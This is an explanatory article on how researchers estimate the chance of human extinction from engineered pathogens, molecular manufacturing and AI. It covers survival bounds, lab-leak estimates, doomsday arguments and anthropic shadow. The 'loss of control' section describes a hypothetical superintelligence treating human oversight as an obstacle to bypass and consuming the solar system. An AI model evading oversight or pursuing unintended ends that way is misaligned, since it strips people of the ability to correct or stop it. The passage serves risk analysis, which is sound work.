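# How likely is humanity to destroy itself with genetic engineering, molecular manufacturing or AI in the coming decades?

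## What is being estimated

Human extinction through technology would mean that people end their own species, on purpose or by mistake, with something they have made. Scientists began to discuss this possibility seriously after the first nuclear weapons. Since the 1980s, much of the discussion has moved to three technologies that were then new or hypothetical: genetic engineering, molecular manufacturing and artificial intelligence (AI). Estimates of the danger range from a small fraction of one percent to ten percent or more. They differ partly because people disagree about the danger itself, and partly because people who seem to be answering the same question are estimating different outcomes over different periods.

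### The three technologies

Genetic engineering is the deliberate alteration of an organism's genes. The worry here is about pathogens (disease-causing organisms) that people have altered or built. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the field, knows of no credible account of how a natural disease could be the main cause of human extinction. But a designer could choose a pathogen's traits. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, imagined a "doomsday virus" that spreads for a long time before symptoms appear and then kills most of those it has infected. In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to work towards "mirror bacteria", whose molecules would be mirror images of those in all existing life. The immune systems of people, animals and plants would probably fail to stop such bacteria.

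Molecular manufacturing, also called atomically precise manufacturing, means building products by placing molecules one at a time under machine control. Nobody can do this yet, and most of what is now called nanotechnology is something different. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, points out that carbon nanotubes and DNA origami (strands of DNA folded into shapes) count as nanotechnology but provide no way to build large objects from programmed instructions. People fear molecular manufacturing because a machine able to build almost anything could also build copies of itself. Bostrom described bacteria-sized robots that feed on dirt or other organic matter and multiply until they have eaten the biosphere, poisoned it or blocked out its sunlight.

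Artificial intelligence means computer systems that do work for which people need intelligence. It already exists, unlike molecular assemblers, but it does no bodily harm by itself as a virus does, so explaining how it could kill everyone takes more steps. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes three ways researchers have proposed this could happen. People could use AI to fight more destructive wars. AI could advance other dangerous sciences, such as biology, faster than governments can respond. Or people could build artificial general intelligence, a system with superhuman abilities to reason and plan, and then lose control of it. Researchers discuss loss of control most, and it has the most direct link to extinction.

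### How they came to be grouped

Each fear has its own, older history. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024) traces the idea of a catastrophe caused by autonomous machines to an 1863 essay by Samuel Butler. In Mary Shelley's novel *The Last Man* (1826), humanity dies out, mostly of plague. Molecular manufacturing reached a wide public much later, through the engineer Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986), a mostly hopeful book in which tiny assemblers, with help from artificial intelligences, make goods cheap and cure almost any disease. In a long section on dangers, Drexler also warned that tough artificial "bacteria" could outcompete real ones and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". Specialists came to call this the "gray goo" problem.

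In the magazine essay *Why the future doesn't need us*, Bill Joy (2000), then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, gave two reasons for treating genetics, nanotechnology and robotics as one problem. The first is that they share the power to self-replicate, so one organism or robot can become many, whereas a bomb goes off only once. The second is that they are easier to get hold of than the weapons of the twentieth century. A nuclear weapon takes rare materials and closely guarded information, but Joy thought knowledge alone would be enough for the new technologies, which would put "accidents and abuses" within reach of small groups. The replication argument fits pathogens well, since viruses already copy themselves, but it fits AI rather loosely. Joy granted that runaway copying inside a computer network at worst disables machines, and the danger he saw came from robots,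 which act in the physical world. Later writers on AI have worried more about what a very capable system could do than about how many copies of it there are.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2002 paper grouped risks by outcome, whatever their cause, so it listed engineered viruses with asteroids and nuclear war. Beard and Torres date the study of existential risk as a unified field from that paper. Bostrom also ranked the ways in which intelligent life on Earth might suddenly end, from most to least probable, but stressed that the order was a basis for discussion. He put deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, nuclear war second, the possibility that the world is a computer simulation and someone switches it off third, badly programmed superintelligence fourth and an engineered pathogen fifth. Attention has shifted a good deal since then. ÓhÉigeartaigh's review discusses AI and engineered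 biology at length but has only one sentence on atomically precise manufacturing.

In July 2008 Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute held a conference in Oxford on global catastrophic risks and launched a book of the same name. According to Reason's *Will Humanity Survive the 21st Century?*, a dispatch from the opening evening, Bostrom defended the broad topic by arguing that the risks often share causal links and raise the same problems of method, and that anyone setting priorities has to consider them together. He told the audience that the biggest risks came from humans and were probably decades away.

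### Abuse, accident and loss of control

Abuse is the deliberate use of a technology to cause mass harm. Few people want to do this, but some do. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites Aum Shinrikyo, a cult that tried to turn anthrax into a weapon, carried out nerve-agent attacks, and hoped to kill everyone except its own few thousand members. States can also abuse a technology without wanting to end the world. Two rivals with molecular manufacturing might each build up weapons quickly and each gain by striking first. Bostrom cites an argument that this standoff would be less stable than the nuclear one.

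A catastrophe could result from an accident as well as from deliberate misuse. Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus to control mice accidentally produced a mousepox strain that killed all the unvaccinated animals it infected. Bostrom worried less about accidents with nanotechnology than about misuse, because engineers could make the machines depend on a chemical that does not occur in nature, or avoid self-replication altogether. The distinction is less clear when states hold the weapons, because a state that keeps a weapon only to deter others could still set it off by mistake, as the nuclear powers could.

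Loss of control, which applies to AI alone, means that a system pursues ends people did not intend and they can no longer stop it. In Bostrom's example, someone asks a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it converts all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. Although this begins with a mistake, it differs from an ordinary accident, such as the escape of a virus, because a sufficiently capable AI system might "perceive human oversight as an obstacle to be bypassed", in ÓhÉigeartaigh's words. Precautions that would contain an ordinary accident could then fail because the system can plan around them.

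The routes also overlap. If a terrorist designs a pathogen with the help of an AI model, one forecaster may count the deaths under biology, another under AI and a third under both. Adding up separate estimates for each technology can therefore count the same case twice.

### Three outcomes, three numbers

Extinction means the death of all humans, or of so many that the species cannot recover. Researchers who need a question with a clear answer define extinction by a population threshold. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting contest for specialists and proven generalist forecasters, it meant a world population below 5,000.

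An existential catastrophe is extinction or any other permanent destruction of humanity's prospects. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives examples in which people survive. In one, a war or pandemic leaves a much smaller population living at subsistence level, and advanced civilisation never returns. In another, an oppressive regime uses advanced technology to control the whole world permanently. Such cases are hard to forecast because the forecaster must judge whether the damage would be permanent. Greaves notes that if an existential catastrophe is defined by its actual results, someone living just after a worldwide takeover could not be certain that one had occurred, because the takeover might not last.

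"Global catastrophe" is the loosest of the three terms. ÓhÉigeartaigh lists thresholds that include ten million deaths and a tenth of the world's population. The main forecasting studies use the death of more than 10% of living people within five years. *The extinction tournament*, an essay on the tournament, doubts that anything in recorded history meets this threshold. The Black Death and the Mongol conquests each killed about a fifth of humanity, but over decades. Even specialists use the terms loosely. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, who worked on the tournament, calls the 10% threshold a type of "existential catastrophe", although almost 90% of people could survive it.

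A person can, without contradiction, give global catastrophe and extinction very different probabilities. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the tournament's median superforecaster (a generalist with a record of accurate short-range forecasts) put the chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 at 9% and the chance of extinction at 1%. The median domain expert put them at 20% and 6%. Extinction is less likely because it requires a catastrophe that reaches people in nearly every environment on Earth and leaves any survivors unable to feed themselves or have children.

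The size of the gap depends on the technology. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a poll taken at the Oxford conference, reports median estimates for an engineered pandemic of 10% for a billion deaths and 2% for extinction. For superintelligent AI, both medians were 5%. Apparently many respondents thought that an AI able to kill a billion people would go on to kill everyone. The probability of existential catastrophe can also differ from the other two. Someone who expects AI systems to take power permanently but without mass killing should give existential catastrophe a high probability and the other two outcomes low ones. A figure for "AI risk" therefore means little unless the reader knows which of the three outcomes it refers to.

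### Frequency and credence

The word "chance" in "a 5% chance of extinction by 2100" is also ambiguous. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) distinguish two notions of probability in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*. On the frequentist view, a probability reflects how often something has happened over many trials or years. This view suits asteroids. If a body at least a kilometre wide hits the Earth about once in 500,000 years, the chance of a hit in any single year is about one in 500,000. On the Bayesian view, a probability is a credence, a measure of how strongly someone believes that something will happen.

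Nobody can estimate the probability of human extinction from how often it has happened, because it has never happened, and if it did, nobody would be left to make the estimate. Any estimate is therefore a credence, meaning a degree of belief. Laboratory leaks and terrorist attacks happen often enough to count, and their frequencies can inform that credence, but somebody has to judge how far such events bear on extinction.

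The first atomic test, in 1945, illustrates what such a credence means. Edward Teller had calculated that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. According to Joy, a revised calculation reduced the estimated probability to three in a million. The physicists had no earlier atomic explosions from which to calculate a frequency, so the figure described their knowledge. Physicists now know that the atmosphere could not have caught fire, and in that sense the risk was always zero. Bostrom still counts it as a real existential risk because people have to make decisions using what they know at the time.

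Credences are subjective but not arbitrary. People should give reasons for their credences that others can criticize, and should revise them by Bayes' theorem as evidence comes in. The theorem says that the new odds equal the old odds multiplied by how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose one person starts with a 10% credence in catastrophe (odds of 1 to 9) and another with 0.1% (1 to 999), and both learn something twice as probable if catastrophe is coming as if it is not. Their credences rise to about 18% and 0.2%. Neither has made an error, but their credences still differ by a factor of about 90. Enough evidence would bring them together, but evidence about extinction is sparse, so, as Beard and colleagues point out, the starting credence, or prior, matters far more than it does in most of science.

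### From a yearly hazard to a total

Estimates cover different periods, so comparing them takes some arithmetic. Let h be the annual hazard, the probability that the event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. The chance of getting through one year is 1 − h. If h never changes, the chance of getting through n years in a row is (1 − h)^n, and the chance that the event happens at some point in those years is

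1 − (1 − h)^n

With an annual hazard of 0.1%, the risk over a century is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%. That is slightly less than 10%, the sum of a hundred yearly risks, because the event can happen only once.

A constant hazard is a reasonable assumption for asteroids, which hit Earth at much the same rate from one century to the next, but a poor one for a technology that does not exist yet. A steady 0.1% a year implies a risk of about 2% in the first twenty years and 9.5% over the century. If nobody can build a molecular assembler in the first twenty years, however, assemblers pose no risk in that time, and the whole 9.5% has to fall in the remaining eighty. When the hazard varies, (1 − h)^n is replaced by the product (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − hₙ), which requires a separate value for every year and therefore a judgment about when the technology will arrive.

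The hazard may also change after that. Bostrom expected destructive nanobots to be easier to develop than a defence against them, so the dangerous years would be those after the nanobots exist but before the defence does. People's reactions to danger can also change the hazard. Beard and colleagues generally read published estimates as assuming that humanity will keep reducing risk about as much as it does now, and they suspect that this overstates the danger because it leaves out safeguards not yet invented.

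Beard and colleagues reviewed 67 published claims about the probability of 13 kinds of hazard and found no method that was best for every purpose. Some researchers extrapolate from the record of past disasters and extinctions. Others reason from very general premises, such as humanity's position in its own history. Engineers, biologists and computer scientists examine what each technology can do, both in theory and in the laboratory. Modellers break a catastrophe into steps and multiply the probabilities. When these methods can't provide an estimate, researchers ask people for their judgement, individually, in surveys or in forecasting tournaments with prizes for accuracy. A few researchers have changed only the wording of the question to see how much the answers change.

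## What the historical record shows

*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses humanity's long survival to work out how large the risk of extinction from natural causes could be.

### Two hundred thousand years of survival

If the annual hazard has a constant value μ, the probability that a species lasts at least t years is

e^(−μt)

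If the annual hazard μ is constant, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt), which for small hazards is almost the same as the (1 − h)^n used earlier. Fossils from Ethiopia show that anatomically modern humans have existed for about 200,000 years. If the natural hazard were 1 in 87,000 a year, μt would be 2.3, and humans would have had only about a 10% chance of lasting this long. At 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance drops to about one in a million. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore conclude that the natural hazard is probably below 1 in 87,000 a year and almost certainly below 1 in 14,000. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, lowers the probable upper limit to 1 in 870,000 a year.

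The true hazard may be well below these upper bounds. Even 1 in 87,000 a year is only about 0.1% over a century. Extinction rates for mammals are consistent with a lower hazard. The highest rate that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about 1 in 560,000 a year for each species. They also checked whether their calculation is biased because only survivors can make it, and found little bias in the models they thought plausible.

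The same calculation gives a much weaker limit on the hazard for the period since 1945, when people first had nuclear weapons. An annual extinction hazard of nearly 3% (2.3 divided by 80) would have left a 10% chance of surviving the about 80 years since then. By the standard that produced the figure of 1 in 87,000, the record since 1945 cannot rule out a hazard that high. If it continued, extinction within the next 80 years would be about 90% likely. Few people think the danger is so great, but they need a reason other than survival since 1945 to think it is lower.

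Eighty years of survival also provide little evidence about smaller hazards. Suppose someone thinks annual hazards of 0.1% and 0.01% are equally likely. Humanity would have had a 92% chance of surviving 80 years under the first and a 99% chance under the second, so by Bayes' theorem, their credence in the higher hazard should fall only from 50% to 48%. The evidence is weaker still for newer technologies. Ten years of survival alongside a new technology do not rule out an annual risk of 20%, because humanity would still have about an 11% chance of surviving that long.

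The longer record cannot fill the gap, because the calculation only works if the hazard has not increased since the distant past. Early humans did not live with engineered viruses or AI systems, so their survival is no evidence that people can survive them. Natural hazards that modern life has made worse are an intermediate case. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports a caution from the risk researcher Seth Baum that the bound does not account for the fragility of modern civilisation, which could make a hazard that early humans withstood more dangerous now. The bound still helps a little here because, according to Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, anyone who puts the chance of extinction from a natural disease above 1 in 1,000 a year has to believe that modern conditions have multiplied the old risk by at least 14, and perhaps by more than 870.

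### Extrapolating from smaller disasters

Small disasters happen often enough to count, and if their sizes follow a regular pattern, a researcher can extend the pattern to sizes that nobody has seen. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, did this for biological attacks. They assumed a power law, in which the share of attacks that kill at least x people is

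x^(−α)

The exponent α determines how quickly attacks become rarer as they get larger. Millett and Snyder-Beattie took a value of 0.5 from earlier research on terrorism with chemical and biological weapons, rather than fitting it themselves. With that value, an attack that kills ten times as many people is about three times rarer.

They then extended the pattern to five billion deaths. Five billion to the power −0.5 is about 0.000014, so roughly one attack in 70,000 would be that large. They assumed one attack a year and guessed that a tenth of attacks that large would end in extinction as society broke down. That gives an annual extinction risk of 1.4 in a million, or about 0.014% over a century. For war, they used an exponent of 0.41 and one new war every two years, and assumed that biological weapons would account for a tenth of the wars with five billion deaths. That gives an annual risk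 of 0.5 in a million.

Both results depend heavily on the exponent. With 0.4 in place of 0.5, the terrorism estimate is about nine times higher, and with 0.6 it is about nine times lower. An exponent of 1 would make it about 70,000 times lower. The exponent is hard to estimate precisely from small samples of attacks, and the pattern might not hold at sizes nobody has observed. The deadliest biological attack in Millett and Snyder-Beattie's data was a Japanese attack in China that caused an outbreak and killed an estimated 30,000 people. Five billion deaths would be about 170,000 times as many. A pathogen that spreads by itself might make enormous death tolls more common than the power law implies, while remote populations and medical countermeasures might make them rarer.

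The estimate is also unreliable for small attacks. The figure of one attack a year comes from a list of 42 incidents between 1972 and 2014, of which only the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States killed anybody, yet the formula treats every attack as killing at least one person. Counting only the fatal attack would divide the estimate by about 40. *From pandemics to preparedness* gives a different count, 33 biological attacks by terrorists from 1970 to 2019, which would lower the estimate by only a third. The extrapolation also seems to mix the dead with the injured. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's example of an attack with more than 1,000 casualties is the work of the cult Aum Shinrikyo, whose 1995 nerve-agent attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people and injured more than 6,000, according to Fox News.

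These corrections would lower the estimate, but Millett and Snyder-Beattie call it conservative because it leaves out new technology, which they consider the main source of future risk. They offer it as a rough first guess and say it could be wrong by many orders of magnitude. It is most useful for showing what the past would imply if attackers never became more capable.

### The dispute over laboratory escapes

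Laboratory accidents are better documented than attacks. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* (Merler, Ajelli and colleagues, 2013) cites 639 reports of possible releases of dangerous agents in the United States from 2004 to 2010. Eleven of these involved an infected worker, and none of those workers died or infected anyone else.

In 2014 the US government paused new funding for experiments that might make influenza and two kinds of coronavirus more virulent or more transmissible in mammals. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, supported the pause with a model in which a worker catches the virus and the infection then spreads out of control. They estimated the chance of a worker being infected at 0.2% per laboratory per year, based on four infections in about 2,044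 laboratory-years in high-containment laboratories. From published models of influenza outbreaks, they took a 5% to 60% chance that such an infection would spread out of control. Multiplying the two gives a 0.01% to 0.1% chance that a laboratory doing this work starts a pandemic in a given year. They estimated that such a pandemic would kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people, although the inputs they list multiply to about 17 million at the low end.

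Fouchier (2015), a virologist who runs such experiments in Rotterdam, kept the two steps but changed the numbers in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*. He pointed out that none of the recorded infections involved a virus, so he started with less than one infection per 70,000 worker-years. He divided this by 10 to account for sealed cabinets, training and working in pairs, then reduced it further for vaccination and antiviral drugs. For the second step, he divided by 100 because treated workers would shed less virus, by another 100 for quarantine, and by 2 because the viruses had adapted to ferrets rather than people.

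| For one laboratory with ten workers | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier |
|---|---|---|
| Worker infected, per year | 1 in 500 | less than 1 in 1 million |
| Chance that the infection spreads | 5% to 60% | 0.00025% to 0.003% |
| Infection that spreads, per year | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | less than 1 in 33 billion |

The estimates for the first step differ by a factor of about 2,000 and those for the second by about 20,000, which multiply to a gap of about 40 million. Beard and colleagues describe the gap as more than seven orders of magnitude and use it to show that a method can be clear without being objective. Three round numbers, the 10 and the two 100s, account for a factor of 100,000.

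Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, called the factor of 10 and the factor of 100 for quarantine arbitrary. They thought a factor of 5 to 8 was more realistic than 100 for the reduction in virus shedding. They also objected to the starting estimate of the infection rate. If nobody has seen an event in n years, its true annual rate could still be as high as about 3 divided by n. This is the same reasoning as the survival bound, but with a 5% standard instead of 10%. A record of no viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years is therefore compatible with a rate of up to 0.15% a year, not far below the 0.2% that Fouchier wanted to replace.

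Lipsitch and Inglesby's most damaging objection is that Fouchier multiplies the risk reductions from each safeguard, which is valid only if each one works regardless of whether the others do. Quarantine and antiviral drugs both depend on somebody noticing the exposure. If one infection in a hundred goes unnoticed, those two safeguards together cannot reduce the risk by much more than a hundredfold, however good each is. Lipsitch and Inglesby cite three accidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in which staff moved dangerous material out of a high-containment laboratory because they thought it was harmless, so the safeguards there could not protect people in the second laboratory.

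Fouchier's laboratory did take more than the usual precautions, and Lipsitch and Inglesby agreed that a risk assessment should take account of them. But a figure of once in 33 billion years is justified only if we can be nearly certain that no single failure would defeat several precautions at once, and a few decades of laboratory work cannot make us that certain. Lipsitch and Inglesby's higher estimate is easier to defend as a rough figure for ordinary high-containment laboratories, though it relies on only four infections, none of them viral. The overall risk also depends on the number of laboratories. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* (2026) counts 14 that were working on modified avian influenza in 2017. At Lipsitch and Inglesby's rates, 14 laboratories would have a combined chance of roughly 0.1% to 1.4% a year of starting a pandemic.

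Even the worst of these pandemics would leave most people alive. To estimate the risk of extinction, Millett and Snyder-Beattie took similar accident estimates, added an allowance for deliberate misuse, and assumed that one in 10,000 such pandemics would lead to an existential catastrophe. This gave an annual risk of between 0.016 and 0.8 in a million. They admit that the 1 in 10,000 figure is "somewhat arbitrary", and a better one could not be calculated from laboratory records.

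### People who have tried

Eleven states ran biological weapons programmes between 1915 and 1994, according to the histories that Millett and Snyder-Beattie consulted. Those histories also record 18 cases of use or possible use in 85 years. Soviet scientists developed agents that were more virulent than natural ones and resisted treatment. But Millett and Snyder-Beattie found no evidence that any state had tried to make a weapon capable of ending the species. States may have held back partly because releasing a highly contagious pathogen would endanger their own people. Millett and Snyder-Beattie warn that a government could still build such a weapon as a deterrent if international relations became less stable. The record shows that states will spend heavily on turning disease into a weapon, but it can't be used to estimate how often they would build one that could cause extinction.

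The groups that wanted to kill everyone, or nearly everyone, had far fewer resources. One, R.I.S.E., hoped to protect nature by killing most of humanity with disease. Another, the Gaia Liberation Front, wrote that engineered viruses could cause human extinction. Aum Shinrikyo, which went furthest, had money and scientific training, yet it failed in ten attempts to spread anthrax or botulinum toxin, according to *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack* (2025). *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* (2022) lists only one successful terrorist attack with a highly dangerous pathogen in those four decades, the anthrax letters, which killed five people. Investigators concluded that the sender was an American bioweapons researcher who had stolen the anthrax from work.

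Analysts disagree about what to learn from Aum. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, argued that if such a rich and determined group could not make biological weapons, they must be much harder to make than many people had claimed. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, studied the cult with colleagues a decade later and was struck by its persistence. Its chemists blundered repeatedly but produced a working nerve agent. In CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), Danzig explains that the biologists did worse because growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe.

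The two readings are compatible. Aum's failure is good evidence that making a biological weapon in the 1990s took practical skill that money could not quickly buy, but poor evidence about the next group's chances. Even if the ten attempts had been independent, ten failures would be compatible with a success rate of about one in four, and these came from a single organisation that probably repeated its mistakes. Aum was also trying to spread anthrax and a toxin, neither of which passes readily from person to person, so a successful attack would have killed many people in Tokyo but would not have wiped out humanity.

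### Near misses

A list of disasters leaves out the occasions when one almost happened. Woo (2018) argues in *Counterfactual Disaster Risk Analysis* that risk analysts should count these near misses as data, because what happened is only one of the ways events could have gone. For each near miss, the analyst asks what small change would have led to disaster and how likely that change was. The annual probability of a disaster is the yearly frequency of near misses multiplied by the chance that a near miss becomes a disaster.

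Woo's main example is the volcano on the Caribbean island of Montserrat. A standard catalogue published shortly before 1995 listed a single eruption there, in 1630, which would suggest a yearly chance of about 0.3%. But the volcano also had three periods of unrest, in the 1890s, 1930s and 1960s. Woo treats these as failed eruptions and gets about 1% a year, which implies that each had roughly a one-in-three chance of becoming a real one. The volcano erupted in 1995 and destroyed the island's capital two years later. The example is persuasive, but Woo chose it knowing how it ended. An analyst who overestimates the danger of each near miss will also overestimate the overall risk.

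Foiled plots are harder to interpret, because each is evidence both that attackers exist and that the defences worked. Woo estimates that the 2006 plot to blow up as many as seven transatlantic aircraft with liquid explosives had about an 8% chance of success. The chance was low mainly because the plot needed many people. Woo estimates that Western security services have a 95% chance of stopping a plot with ten members by tracing their contacts, but only a 26% chance of stopping one person acting alone. If new technology allows one person to do what once took a large organisation, the security services' past success will be a poor guide to their future success.

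*Stochastic Modeling of Possible Pasts to Illuminate Future Risk*, by Woo and Johnson, later applied the method to disease. It imagines a worse version of Middle East respiratory syndrome, a coronavirus disease, and argues that studying this scenario in 2015 would have left the world better prepared for COVID-19. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues make a similar estimate for nuclear war, using the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy put the odds of war at between one in three and even. If a nuclear war had a one in a thousand chance of causing human extinction, the risk of extinction that year was at least 1 in 3,000. They are almost certain that the yearly risk from natural causes is less than a quarter of that. But their estimate for nuclear war relies on Kennedy's personal judgement and an assumed chance that such a war would cause extinction.

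Counting near misses can improve an estimate of how often a catastrophe begins, but not of how often one ends in extinction. The closest evidence on extinction comes from peoples whom new diseases almost wiped out. Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite the Western Abenaki of north-eastern North America, who lost 98% of their population after contact with Europeans. Losing the same share of the world's population today would leave about 160 million people alive, far above the forecasting tournament's extinction threshold of 5,000. Disease has wiped out species, including several amphibians and a rat on Christmas Island, but none of them lived worldwide or could study what was killing them.

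The historical record is even less informative about AI and molecular manufacturing. Beard and colleagues found one attempt, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, to extrapolate from past failures of AI systems, but it did not produce a probability. Molecular manufacturing has no record because it does not exist yet.

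## What can be argued from first principles

One can try to estimate the probability of extinction from general facts, such as how long humanity has existed or how many people might soon have a dangerous tool. This kind of reasoning doesn't depend on the track record of the technologies.

### The doomsday argument, counted in years

The astrophysicist Richard Gott thought of a simple version in 1969, when he visited the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. He had no special knowledge of East–West relations and assumed that his visit came at a random moment in the wall's life. There was then a 50% chance that the visit came in the middle half of that life. The wall would have 24 years left (three times its age) if he was at the start of the middle half, and two years and eight months left (a third of its age) if he was at the end. So there was a 50% chance that the wall would last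 between two years and eight months and 24 years more. It came down 20 years later, as Gott (1997) recounts in *A grim reckoning*.

The same reasoning works for any level of confidence. If a fraction f of something's life has passed, its future is (1 − f)/f times as long as its past. If f is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, it has a 95% chance of being between 1/40 and 39/40, which makes the future between 1/39 and 39 times as long as the past. In *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993), Gott applied this to humanity. A past of 200,000 years gives a 95% chance that the species will last between 5,100 years and 7.8 million years more.

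In this version of the argument, the chance that humanity ends within the next t years is t/(t + 200,000), or about 0.05% for the next century.

Gott (2007), in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, reports several tests of the rule. The largest covered the 313 heads of state and government in power on the day the 1993 paper came out. Ten years later, 312 of the cases had an outcome, and the 95% interval had been right in 295 of them, or 94.6%. This shows that the rule works on average for a large group of things observed at an arbitrary moment. It can still fail badly for a single case if the observer has other information about it. For example, it gives a ten-day-old puppy a 97.5% chance of dying within 13 months. Gott accepts that the rule does not apply to puppies chosen because they are young, or to a marriage on the day of the wedding, because the guests are there to see it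 begin.

The present may be a special time, like a wedding, rather than a random one, because it falls in the first decades of genetic engineering and AI. Gott replies that most people live in populous centuries, which produce many discoveries, so nobody should be surprised to live among them. If one of today's discoveries were about to secure a billion-year future, almost everyone would live after it, and a person alive now would be very unusual. That reply counts against optimism about the new technologies, but it gives no reason to think that they leave the danger of the next few decades at its prehistoric average.

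### Counted in people

The physicist Brandon Carter and the philosopher John Leslie counted people instead of years and started from a prior. Leslie explained the method with two urns. The first holds balls numbered 1 to 10 and the second, balls numbered 1 to 1,000. You choose an urn at random, draw a ball and get number 7. You had a 1 in 10 chance of drawing that number from the first urn and a 1 in 1,000 chance from the second, so by Bayes' theorem the odds are now 100 to 1 that you chose the first.

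Now replace the balls with people, numbered in order of birth. About 100 billion people have lived so far, so anyone alive today has a number of roughly 100 billion. Suppose that the total will be either 200 billion or 200 trillion, and that you start with a 5% credence in the smaller total. If you are equally likely to be any of the people who will ever live, your number is a thousand times more probable on the smaller total than on the larger. The new odds are

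(0.05 / 0.95) × 1,000 ≈ 53 to 1

in favour of the smaller total, which is a credence of about 98%.

At the present rate of roughly 130 million births a year, another 100 billion people would take nearly 800 years to arrive, so saying anything about the coming decades requires splitting the 5% on the smaller total. Suppose you put 1% on a total of 110 billion, which at the present birth rate means extinction in about 80 years, and 4% on 200 billion. If the argument is sound, the same calculation raises the 1% to about 31% and the 4% to about 68%. The size of the increase depends on how many people the long future is assumed to contain. With two trillion people instead of 200 trillion, the 1% rises to only 12%.

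### Objections and replies

Both versions treat you as a random draw from some group, which philosophers call the reference class, and the result depends on which group it is. In Gott's version, the random draw is a moment in the life of the species. If it were a birth instead, the chance of extinction within the next century would be 13/113, or about 12%, because about 13 billion births would follow the 100 billion so far. That is more than 200 times the figure based on years. If the reference class contains only biological humans, their peaceful replacement by intelligent machines would fulfil the prediction without a catastrophe.

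*Apocalypse Now?* (2016) defends the argument, claiming that having several reference classes does no harm as long as people choose among them without bias. It estimates an annual risk of global catastrophe above 0.2%, which would be about 18% over a century. But an unbiased choice requires a list of eligible classes, and people can disagree about the list for the same reasons they disagree about which class to use. Beard and colleagues found that writers had used doomsday arguments to support risk estimates ranging from below 2.5% over the next 5,100 years to 20% over the next hundred.

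Another objection is that the calculation ignores the evidence of your own existence. According to the self-indication assumption, which the physicist Ken Olum and others have defended, your existence is evidence that many people exist, because a larger population includes more people you could have been. Your existence therefore favours a total of 200 trillion over 200 billion by a factor of 1,000. Your birth number favours the smaller total by the same factor, so the two cancel and your credence stays at 5%.

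Defenders of the doomsday argument have two replies. The first is that self-indication justifies too much confidence. If one theory of the universe implied a trillion times as many people as its rival, a physicist who accepted self-indication would have to be almost certain of that theory before doing any experiment. The second, from Gott, is that anyone who estimates humanity's prospects by looking at the actual human race has already allowed for its existence and should not do so again. But the doomsday argument may also count evidence twice. Someone who arrives at a 5% risk by studying pathogens and weapons also knows roughly what year it is and how many people have lived, so the 5% may already allow for birth number.

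If a fair coin, not yet tossed, will decide whether humanity ends tomorrow or survives until 200 trillion people have been born, the doomsday calculation gives odds of 2,000 to 1 that it will land on extinction. It is hard to believe that anyone could know this about a fair coin. The philosopher Teruji Thomas has argued that people in ordinary situations should match their credences to the known chances, whatever that implies for the strange situation of someone who does not yet know who or when they are. On that view, we should give extinction a 50% probability, and knowing our birth number doesn't change that.

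Leslie used the argument to raise an estimate already based on particular dangers. Beard and colleagues think it is legitimate to use doomsday arguments this way, as a guide to priors, though they give them their lowest grade for rigour, for handling uncertainty and for practical use. Even for this purpose the argument has a serious weakness, because whether the probability shifts from 5% to 98% depends on an assumption that no observation could test.

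### The anthropic shadow

A species can study the geological record only if it has survived, so it can't find evidence there of its own extinction. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that this makes the past look safer than it was. Suppose that a planet has a 50% chance of a giant volcanic eruption in a given million years, and that its inhabitants have a one in ten chance of surviving such an eruption. Of 100 such planets, 50 have no eruption, and the inhabitants survive on five of the other 50. Only five of the 55 planets that are still inhabited, or one in 11, have an eruption in their geological record. If the inhabitants took one in 11 as the true chance, they would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5.

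The factor grows as the disaster becomes deadlier. For events that nobody survives, Ćirković and colleagues conclude that "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates". They apply this mainly to natural hazards known from the geological record, such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes, and say that we can learn little about man-made dangers from deep history in any case. But the same reasoning might seem to apply to the decades since 1945, because only survivors can look back on them.

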